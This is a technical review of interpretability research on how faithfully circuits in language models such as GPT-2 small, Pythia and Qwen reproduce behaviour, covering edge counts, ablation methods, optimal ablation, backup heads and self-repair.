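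To find circuits, Elimadi scored every edge using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method uses gradients to estimate how much the task score would change if the edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, which for IOI was the same sentence with the two names swapped. Using gradients avoids running the model separately for every edge. A circuit of size k consists of the k edges with the largest estimated effects, whether positive or negative. All other edges carried their values from the corrupted prompt.

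The table gives the normalised faithfulness of circuits of different sizes. The adversarially trained model is the one that best withstood attack.

| Edges kept | IOI, control | IOI, adversarially trained | Greater-than, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
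| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On IOI, the control needed 512 edges to reach 70% faithfulness, 1,000 to reach 85%, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000, about half the model's edges, to reach 95%. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the smallest size that reaches 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000 edges.

Adding edges helps much less as the circuit grows. Going from 512 to 1,000 edges adds 14 percentage points, while the next 7,000 add four in total, or about a fiftieth as much per edge.

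This is roughly what we'd expect if thousands of omitted edges each helped a little. A search that tests edges one at a time will drop nearly all of these. For example, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.0001 and 30,000 removals, the increases could add up to 3, even though each one is below 0.0001.

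But small helpful contributions can't explain everything in the curves. On greater-than, the circuit with 4,000 edges does no better than the one with 128. On IOI, every circuit with 64 edges or fewer scored below zero, which is worse than ablating everything. Elimadi thinks this is probably because the ranking doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so harmful edges enter the circuit early.

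The adversarially trained model reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 edges, a quarter of what the control needed, and 95% with 2,000, an eighth of what the control needed. Four of the six adversarial runs passed a check that their robustness was not an artefact of a weak attack. Each of these four needed at most 2,000 edges for 90%, and 2,000 for 95%. A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, gave similar results: 1,000 edges against 4,000 for 90%, and 2,000 against 8,000 for 95%. The advantage disappeared at lower faithfulness, where the main adversarially trained model needed 1,000 edges for 70% and the control needed 512.

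Elimadi's main question was whether models with tidier internal representations also have smaller circuits. One measure of tidiness was the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as sums of a few features. On IOI prompts, 1,612 features were active in the control and 1,196 in the adversarially trained model. The adversarially trained model, the tidier of the two, had the smaller circuit only at high faithfulness.

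Both models have the same graph and do IOI almost equally well, so neither the task nor the size of the network determines how many edges a 95% circuit needs. Some methods train models to have small circuits, but the adversarial training was not designed to do this.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. Adversarial training may concentrate the computation in fewer edges. It may also make the model less sensitive to wrong values on the edges outside the circuit, since it trains the model to handle perturbed inputs. Elimadi's experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

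Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model on a single set of 200 prompts, so we don't know how much the edge counts would vary with other prompts. The greater-than task doesn't allow a fair comparison, because the adversarially trained model is worse at it (0.442 against 0.671). EAP-IG also may not find the smallest possible circuits. Circuits generally became more faithful when Elimadi chose edges in a way that kept the circuit connected, so part of the shortfall at a given size came from how the method picked edges.

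### Ninety heads for one lookup

Edge counts don't explain why a model would spread a task across so many components. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) propose that it does so because a single head can't add enough to the output.

They studied prompts with up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. Complaints might be labelled "bar" and compliments "foo". Each prompt ends with a new sentence for the model to label. Their task score, the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. They measure it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

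Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads. About twenty heads in its middle layers attach the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend to labels whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy them.

A single reader can already tell the two classes apart weakly, but its output is too small to produce the margin alone. A head's direct effect on the margin depends on how much it attends to the matching labels and on the size of its output weights, and Gao and Gao found no head that added more than 0.2 nats. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore takes at least seven heads, and in practice the model uses many more. When Gao and Gao changed the new sentence to one of the other class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin and 46 for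 80%.

Removing one reader has little effect. Ablating any single reader reduced the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while ablating twenty together reduced it by 0.74. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed the margin by only 0.02.

Gao and Gao also tested whether a few stronger readers could replace the rest. They ablated 17 of the 20 readers, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. When they multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, the loss was still 0.46 nats higher than before the ablation. Multiplying by eight gave a worse result. The ablated readers must therefore supply some information that the other three lack, as well as extra strength.

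The test of the whole circuit kept the identified heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head. This replacement happened only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The full model ran at all earlier positions, including the labels, where it stores the class of each sentence. The test therefore shows whether the circuit can read the stored information, but not whether it can produce it. Ablating the other positions too would probably make the shortfall larger.

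The replacement values also had to come from similar prompts with the same pair of labels. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text instead, their circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads.

The next table shows approximate margins under resample ablation, which we calculated from the changes that Gao and Gao report. "Symbol" labels are strings such as "foo" and "bar", and "rare" labels are words such as "zorp" and "quil".

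| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table give 59% for rare labels and 49% for symbol labels.

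They looked for the missing part by ablating the other heads one group of layers at a time. With symbol labels, ablating those in the first twenty layers lowered the margin by 0.16 nats and ablating those in the next eight lowered it by 0.07, while ablating those in the last eight raised it by 0.09. These effects add up to a loss of 0.14, half of the 0.28 lost when all the other heads are ablated at once, so the omitted heads evidently do more together than the separate tests suggest.

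Gao and Gao repeated the search on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and found 110 more heads. The larger circuit, with 189 heads, had more than twice the full model's margin because many of the late-layer heads it still lacks are negative heads, which they call brakes.

The 79-head circuit performed worse than the full model partly because it was too small, since adding the right heads removed the shortfall. But at 189 heads the margin is well above the full model's, and adding the remaining 963 heads brings it back down, so a larger circuit doesn't always have a larger margin.

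The problem may be worse in larger models. Gao and Gao found the same types of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Ablating the strongest reader reduced the margin by 22% in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. A circuit made of only the few strongest heads would then leave out more of the computation in a larger model. By contrast, a four-layer transformer that they trained on a synthetic version of the task needed only one or two readers.

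### Twenty edges to break a behaviour, thousands to reproduce it

A necessity test can make a circuit look much smaller than a sufficiency test does. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* gives a clear example, using a task in which the model continues a sentence. The next noun should name a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing or an event after "The bridge was flooded by the". The task score is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

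The researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG in four models and took the smallest circuit they tested that reached a faithfulness of 85%. They then ablated only the 20 highest-ranked edges in the full model. For comparison, they ablated many other sets of 20 high-ranking edges.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Circuit's faithfulness | Full model without the top 20 edges | Full model without the most damaging other 20 |
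|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Removing twenty edges was enough to destroy the behaviour in every model, while reproducing it took between 67 and 840 times as many. The likely reason is that the verb determines the answer and only a few edges carry it into the network. One of them, the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, is among the most important in the ranking. If we cut these edges, later parts of the model cannot make up for the loss. But the first MLP layer has little direct effect on the logits, so the model also needs many later parts, mostly MLP layers, to turn the information about the verb into a preference for certain nouns.

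A researcher who included only the edges whose removal breaks the model would get a 20-edge circuit that performs far worse than the full model, so for this task the circuit would be too small.

Percentages can also be misleading. Qwen's circuit is the smallest as a share of its model, with 1.74% of the edges, compared with 7–13% for the other three. But it has about nine times as many edges as the circuit in GPT-2 small. (These counts treat a head's query, key and value edges from the same source as one. If those edges are counted separately, the GPT-2 small circuit has 3,188 edges, or 10% of the model's edges.) Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges at the same 85% cut-off. A fixed limit of that size would be too small for animacy.

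Adding edges to a circuit does not help unless they are the right ones. The researchers removed the whole circuit from GPT-2 small and searched for another among the roughly 29,000 remaining edges. The best one they found, at any size they tried, had a faithfulness of 0.0004. They caution that a different search might find a backup circuit spread over many edges.

### How much of the shortfall size explains

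Researchers deliberately accept some of the shortfall in recent studies. If they stop adding edges once faithfulness reaches 85%, the circuit will usually fall up to 15% short, whatever the model is like. This shortfall comes from a preference for small circuits, so we can learn little from it about how the model works.

In a trivial sense, size explains the whole gap, because a circuit that contains every edge performs as well as the full model. The more useful question is how much of the gap closes while the circuit is still small enough to be worth studying. In Elimadi's control model, an IOI circuit with 3% of the edges falls 13 percentage points short of the full model. Growing the circuit to 12% of the edges recovers three of those points, growing it to 25% recovers four, and growing it to about half recovers 11. A modest increase in size therefore removes about a quarter to a third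 of this shortfall, at least when EAP-IG chooses the edges.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to every circuit. Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit needed only three more nodes to handle lists of years. The version that Shi and colleagues tested could lose half its edges without becoming less faithful, and it did better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

Even where a larger circuit does better, the added edges may not take part in the task. Adding an edge to a circuit restores what the edge normally contributes and also removes the replacement value it would otherwise carry. Suppose an edge has nothing to do with IOI, but its value from the corrupted prompt disturbs a later head used for IOI. Adding this edge raises the circuit's score, so the edge looks like a missing part of the circuit.

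Both effects grow with the number of edges, so we can't separate them by plotting faithfulness against circuit size. We can learn more by keeping the circuit the same and changing the replacement values. If the shortfall then changes a lot, the missing edges' contributions can't be its only cause.

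## What switching off the rest of the model does to the circuit

Several groups have tested the same circuit with different replacement values for the rest of the model, and the scores changed a lot. In the most extreme case, circuits for copying a sequence gave the right answer about 90% of the time with one kind of replacement value and almost never with another. Part of a circuit's shortfall can therefore come from the choice of replacement values. That choice can also hide a shortfall, because some values let much of the omitted network keep contributing to the right answer.

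### What a retained node receives

Suppose a node in an IOI circuit has an omitted input from a head that normally sends it 6 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 4 when it is the second. The output is always about 5, and only the difference of 1 above or below that carries information.

| Ablation | Value the node receives | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | nothing |
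| Zero | 0 | the information is gone, and so is the usual 5 |
| Mean | 5 | the information is gone |
| Resample, from a prompt whose answer is the second name | 4 | the information now favours the second name |

Zero ablation lowers the node's input by 6, but 5 of that is unrelated to this prompt, and training adjusted the node to work with a sum that includes it. When a circuit omits over a hundred inputs to a node, the remaining sum may be far from anything the node received in training. Layer normalisation, which rescales the sum before it reaches the node, can distort it further.

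Mean ablation keeps the constant by replacing the head's output with its average, 5, but this head never outputs 5. If the node responds only to values above 5.5 or below 4.5, it won't respond to the average. The average also depends on how many prompts go into it. Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit scored higher when they averaged over more prompts, probably because an average over a few sentences still contains traces of the particular names in them, which push the model towards wrong answers.

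Resample ablation supplies a value that the head actually produces. Conmy and colleagues preferred it for this reason, citing an argument that zeros and means move the network too far from values it can take. But a realistic value can still be wrong for the prompt. In the example, the resampled value moves the input twice as far as the mean does, and towards the other name. The node may also receive a combination of inputs that never occurs in the full model, because some were computed from one sentence and the rest from another.

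### When the rest of the model favours another answer

In the greater-than task, the replacement values usually come from a prompt with a start year such as 1701, which makes the model favour the years soon after it. This preference was strong enough to bring the score to −36.6% when Hanna and colleagues gave these values to the circuit's own nodes in their necessity test. A model that had no information about the start year and spread its probability evenly over all endings would average about zero, so the replacement values did more than remove the information about the year.

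In a sufficiency test of the published circuit, more than 99% of the model's edges carry these values. An MLP layer in the circuit receives the sum of a few inputs that reflect the 32 and many that reflect the 01, and has to produce the right answer from that sum.

The circuit's score depends on how we switch off the omitted edges. Suppose we treat all the years after 32 as one token and all the earlier years as another, and score the model by the difference between their probabilities. Suppose also that the circuit raises the logit of the later years by 3 relative to the earlier ones, and that the omitted edges normally add 1. The full model has a logit difference of 4 and a score of 0.96. If we only remove what the omitted edges add, the logit difference is 3 and the score is 0.91. If the omitted edges instead subtract 1 because they now carry information about 1701, the logit difference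 is 2 and the score is 0.76. The circuit lacks the same edges in both cases, but its score is 0.06 below the full model's in the first and 0.20 below in the second.

Miller and colleagues saw a larger effect in a circuit for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model had to choose between three sports. With everything mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With everything resample-ablated, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

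The circuit did much better than that under mean ablation, but under resample ablation it also scored 0%. Normalising faithfulness would not raise this score, because the circuit did no better than the fully ablated model. The circuit was proposed to show where the model recalls the fact, with no claim that it included everything needed to answer. Still, a reader who saw only the mean ablation result would think the circuit can do much more than a reader who saw only the resample ablation result.

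### Work that continues outside the circuit

Replacement values can also help a circuit, because they preserve whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common. In the Tracr program that calculates the proportion of tokens that are the letter x, for example, one edge from the token vectors to an attention head matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Miller and colleagues point out that these positions are the same in every prompt. The circuit therefore doesn't need this edge under resample ablation, which leaves the positions intact, but does need it under zero ablation, which destroys them.

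We know exactly how this program works, and it still has two correct circuits. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods with resample ablation but compared the results with circuits that were correct for zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both the searches and the reference circuits, and ran all three methods on edges, every method recovered the circuits perfectly.

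For IOI also, a circuit tested under zero ablation must contain the parts that determine that the next word should be a name. If the replacement values are instead averages over sentences with the same pattern, the rest of the model supplies that information and the circuit only has to choose between the names. A circuit for this narrower task can be smaller, and it may fail under zero ablation even if it correctly describes how GPT-2 small chooses the name.

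The rest of the network can do even more in the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should produce the target word next. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the five repeated words, so the first 16 of the 21 positions are identical in both versions.

The model reads from left to right, so nothing it computes at those 16 positions can depend on the last five. Resample ablation therefore changes nothing there, even in nodes outside the circuit. The usual copying mechanism begins with heads that record, at each position, which word came before it. Resample ablation can't switch these heads off during the first occurrence of the sequence, so a circuit could leave out this half of the mechanism and still pass.

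Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used resample ablation, but also tested mean and zero ablation. Under resample ablation, the circuits in their four larger models gave the right word 88–96% of the time on average. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across all five models. Under zero ablation, it was at most 0.5% in the three largest models, while the two smallest kept some of their accuracy.

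These differences have more than one cause. Mean ablation removes the identity of the words at the first 16 positions, which the circuit may need other nodes to process. Zero ablation also removes the constants. The researchers had searched for these circuits with resample ablation, which makes the comparison unfair to mean and zero ablation. A search under zero ablation might have kept the edges that supply the missing constants. Even so, the same circuit can come within a few percentage points of the full model or fail completely depending on the ablation, so we can't judge the circuit from either result without knowing what the test replaced.

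### Edges, nodes and positions

The best-known faithfulness figure for a language-model circuit comes from Wang and colleagues, who reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They measured this by mean-ablating nodes, keeping each head only at the word positions where the circuit used it.

But Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges. The node test keeps every connection between retained nodes, including some that are not part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the score rose from 87% of the full model's logit difference to nearly 150% on average. The extra connections in the node test must therefore lower the logit difference on balance.

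The docstring circuit also performed well when its discoverers tested it at the level of nodes. It gave the right argument name the highest logit on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Their test used resample ablation and didn't distinguish between word positions, although their description of the circuit specified both edges and positions.

Miller and colleagues varied these choices for both circuits, and some of the changes had opposite effects:

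| Change in the test | IOI circuit | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | score rises | score falls under resample ablation |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | score falls | score falls when ablating edges |
| Keep nodes or edges only at the positions the circuit specifies | score rises | score falls sharply |

The fall in the last row suggests that the docstring circuit's heads do important work at positions missing from the circuit's description. The original test could not have found this gap. By contrast, the IOI circuit scored lower when Miller and colleagues ignored positions, so what its heads do elsewhere in the sentence evidently reduces the logit difference.

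For IOI, resample ablation gave significantly lower scores than mean ablation when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes, but the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated edges.

The docstring results also help explain how a circuit that answers correctly more often than the full model could score lower on nine inputs out of ten when Shi and colleagues tested it. They ablated edges and used a logit-based score, whereas the 58% came from ablating nodes and counting correct answers. Both results can be accurate, but the edge-based one is closer to a test of the circuit as its discoverers described it.

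The direction of the replacement can also make a test more lenient. Instead of replacing values outside the circuit, researchers can run the corrupted prompt and insert clean values at the circuit's nodes. Those clean values come from a run of the full model, so they already include contributions from nodes outside the circuit, and the circuit scores better than it would alone.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same combination of these choices. They recommend that researchers test edges if they describe a circuit as a set of edges, and test individual positions if the circuit specifies them. They see no equally general rule for choosing between mean and resample ablation.

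### How much whole nodes can hide

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits on five sets of words, four grouped by how common the words are and one mixed, and took only the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five. They tested this shared core both with its selected edges alone and with all outgoing edges of its nodes. The increases of up to 85 percentage points from keeping whole nodes were therefore measured on the shared core, not on complete circuits.

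| Model | Complete circuit, selected edges only | Shared core, selected edges only | Shared core, all outgoing edges | Increase for the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 points |
| Pythia 160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 points |
| Pythia 410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% | 48 points |
| Pythia 1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 points |
| Pythia 1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 points |

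In the largest model, the core alone is right on about one prompt in eight, but keeping the extra edges makes it look almost perfect. A researcher who tested only whole nodes would conclude that the core's edges are enough to do the task. Adding the edges shared by most but not all circuits closes nearly all of the gap, so the core lacks something it needs for the task.

Published scores are not typically off by 85 points, though. The complete circuit in the same model already scores 87.9% with only its selected edges, so keeping more edges could raise its score by at most 12 points. Keeping whole nodes raises the score most when the circuit is incomplete, which is when a test should reveal that something is missing.

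Tests that keep whole nodes understate the damage from zero ablation. In the three largest models, zero ablation left accuracy between 35% and 90% when the tests kept whole nodes, but at most 0.5% when they kept only the selected edges. Much of the collapse therefore comes from cutting individual connections between nodes that remain in the network.

### Learning the replacement values

If zeros, means and values from other prompts can all mislead a node, we can look for the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this optimal ablation. For a node A, they choose the constant

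a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) over prompts X from the task.

Here M(X) is the full model's output and M_A(X, a) is its output when A always has the value a. The loss L is the KL divergence between the two outputs. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

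They use this constant to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the node supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of misleading input, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the remaining nodes in a state they weren't trained to handle.

For example, suppose two prompts have the right answers A and B, the model gives the right answer a probability of 100% on each prompt, and only one node tells the prompts apart. Without that node's information, the best a model can do is give each answer 50%, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the node's value from the other prompt, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite.

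No replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The average damage from a randomly chosen value is the average of the damage each possible value would do as a constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. The best constant also contains no information about the individual prompt. If another replacement does more damage, Li and Janson therefore attribute the excess to spoofing. For zero ablation, the excess includes the damage from removing the constant that later nodes normally rely on.

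Each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small was ablated one at a time on IOI prompts. The table gives the result for the median node.

| Replacement value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this value | Share of the damage due to misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 68.3% |
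| Value from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 82.3% |

Matched corrupted prompts, which differ from the clean prompt only in the names, did much better. For the median node, the best constant caused 88.9% as much damage as they did. But averaged over all nodes, matched prompts caused more than eight times as much damage as the best constants (0.0296 against 0.0035), so the difference must be far greater for some nodes than the median suggests. Matched prompts also preserve some information about the clean prompt, so we can't divide their damage into the same two parts.

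Matching matters because a word's position affects what the nodes compute there. IOI prompts have several sentence patterns, so two random prompts may have different words at almost every position. Greater-than prompts all have the same pattern. Li and Janson searched for good circuits under each ablation method. With random prompts, the KL divergence was 1.78 for IOI and 0.06 for greater-than. With matched prompts, it was 0.19 and 0.02. For many tasks, no matched prompt exists. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence moves every later word by one position.

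These circuits also show that a small circuit can score well despite the misleading year in the greater-than test. The one with a divergence of 0.02 had between 200 and 300 edges, about as many as the published circuit, and the search chose those edges while the values for years ending in 01 were in place. Some of the edges may be there because they keep out a misleading value rather than because they help GPT-2 small compare years.

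The percentages for single nodes don't carry over directly to a circuit, where thousands of edges are ablated at once. Li and Janson compared the best 1,000-edge IOI circuits they could find with each type of ablation. The divergence with learned constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means, and 88% lower than with random prompts. If the extra divergence comes from misleading input, that input accounts for about a third of the remaining gap with matched prompts, the most careful of the usual tests, and for most of it with means or random prompts. But the circuits were different in each case, so part of the difference may come from the search for circuits.

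Learned constants might also make a test too easy. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, but it can encode a good guess for the whole task, such as a preference for late years in the greater-than task. Li and Janson checked whether such constants could make any set of edges perform well. On greater-than, random circuits with 200 to 300 edges had an average divergence of 0.90, compared with 0.03 for the selected circuit. On IOI, the figures for somewhat larger circuits were 2.72 and 0.18.

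Learned constants alone therefore don't produce the behaviour. But they did halve the divergence of the random greater-than circuits, which was 1.79 with matched prompts, even though nobody had reason to think the edges in those circuits were important. Some of the improvement in a good circuit's score may also come from the constants rather than the circuit.

The published circuits, which were found by hand, look much better with learned constants. The best circuits of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the published IOI circuit and 42% lower than the published greater-than circuit. With the other ablation methods, circuits with fewer edges than the published ones had divergences 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on greater-than. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the usual tests penalise the published circuits for misleading input. Learned constants could also be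 making up for edges the published circuits lack. Either way, much of these circuits' apparent disadvantage depends on the replacement values.

### The induction circuit

When Shi and colleagues tested the induction circuit with zero ablation, the circuit scored higher than the full model on only 3% of inputs. This shows that the circuit relies on values from outside it. Those values might carry information about the sequence, in which case the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. Or they might be constants that the circuit's nodes need to work normally.

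The second explanation is plausible. The induction circuit passed Shi and colleagues' independence test, as we would expect if the omitted edges supplied mostly constants. Li and Janson's result also fits this explanation: setting a typical node to a better constant did nearly 90% less damage than setting it to zero. But they studied single nodes, in a different model and on a different task.

The collapse of the larger Pythia models under zero ablation is weaker evidence about the induction circuit than the similarity of the tasks suggests. The Pythia circuits were found using resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues found the induction circuit using zero ablation, so their search could keep edges that supply constants the circuit needs. The induction circuit also comes from a much smaller network than the models that collapsed.

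Conmy and colleagues searched for induction circuits using both zeros and corrupted values as replacements. Each search produced its own circuits, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the replacement values from that of choosing different edges. A better experiment would keep the induction circuit's edges fixed and replace the zeros with learned constants. If the circuit then matched the full model, it would not need any information from the omitted edges. If a gap remained after a thorough search for the constants, the circuit would probably lack something that varies with the input. Without that experiment, the 3% figure is not evidence that the induction circuit is too small.

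## Backup parts and parts that oppose the answer

Even with ideal replacement values, we could not infer how much a circuit leaves out from the size of its shortfall. Trained models contain backup parts that contribute little until other parts fail, so a circuit can omit them with almost no loss in performance. Trained models also contain parts that lower the score of the right answer, and omitting these parts raises the circuit's score.

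### Two paths that each suffice

Niels and Iván describe a toy model whose task has two halves. Node A does one half, and node B1 does the other while keeping a third node, B2, inactive. If we ablate B1, B2 becomes active and does B1's half of the task.

| Nodes left running | Task score |
|---|---|
| A, B1 and B2 (full model) | 1 |
| A and B1 | 1 |
| A and B2 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 |

Ablating B1 or B2 alone changes nothing, so a method that scores each node separately gives both a zero. If it then drops every node that scored zero, only A remains and the circuit scores 0.5, although the separate scores implied no loss.

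A method that removes one node at a time and measures again after each removal keeps either B1 or B2. If it keeps B1, the circuit of A and B1 is faithful and minimal but incomplete, like either one of the twin circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. The same backup can therefore lead to a large shortfall or to none, depending on the search method, although the circuit lacks B2 in both cases.

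Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include every backup. A and B1 are enough to explain how the model normally gets its answer, but we also need B2 to predict what happens when someone disables part of the model.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways edges combine at a node as logic gates. A node that receives several edges is an OR gate if any one of them is enough, an AND gate if it needs them all, and an ADDER gate if each edge adds its own share. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, so searching for the smallest circuit leaves out the backups.

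Most searches start from the clean run and corrupt edges to see which ones matter. This finds AND edges, because corrupting any one of them breaks the gate, but it tends to miss OR edges. Starting from the corrupted run and restoring edges finds OR edges, because restoring one is enough to switch its gate on, but it tends to miss AND edges, because restoring only one has no effect.

Chen and colleagues combined the two procedures and tested them in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. The combined search found circuits about as faithful as the usual kind, but removing its circuits from the model did more damage. Two circuits of the same size can therefore be about equally faithful but contain different amounts of the mechanism.

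In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly joined edges from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups, while the AND gates joined edges from heads with different functions. These labels are approximate. Chen and colleagues label an edge OR if only the restoring search finds it, so an edge can get the wrong label when one search keeps more edges than the other. To limit this, they kept roughly the same number of edges in each search.

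### Backups in trained models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the model could still do the task because eight other heads did more of the copying.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this change. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their outputs from before the ablation, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

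These backups are partly active even in the intact model, where they supply 0.57 of the 2.57. A circuit without them might therefore fall short by about a fifth. That shortfall would understate their role, because they can contribute three times as much when the name movers are gone.

A fully dormant backup is harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that it can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of single heads in the intact model. Their method measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers ablated, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, B2's effect grows from 0 to 0.5 when B1 is ablated, while an irrelevant node's effect stays at 0.

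If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time. The best ranking from the intact model does so 67% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Gong and colleagues then added the eight top-ranked heads to an IOI circuit that lacked the backups. Before the addition, the amounts that the circuit and the full model lost without the name movers differed by 0.47. The added heads reduced this difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads did not reduce it.

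The method needs a known set of heads to start from, and the evidence for it is weaker outside this circuit. In eleven of twelve further tests, the ranking agreed with the repair that Gong and colleagues measured, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family recalls facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raises the logit of the model's top answer, and again by how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

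In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer increased the contribution of a later one, which partly compensated for the ablation. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training, so self-repair evidently arises without it.

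Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text, ablating single heads in several families of models. They define

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

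Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits get larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. If the change in scale multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02, the new logit is 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

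Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Finding missing heads could not explain that part. But when Gong and colleagues kept the scale fixed, the effect of ablating the IOI backup heads still grew by about 80% as much as before.

### A test of necessity

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares backups to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw made no difference to the outcome even though it was the cause.

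The IOI heads show the same pattern. Ablating the name movers as a group causes damage of 0.14, while ablating the backups causes 0.74, so the backups rank first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then repeated the ablations while holding other heads later in the network at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not compensate. With this correction, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

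To test whole circuits, they use a measure of necessity called "kill":

kill = (full model − full model with the circuit ablated) / (full model − full model with all heads ablated)

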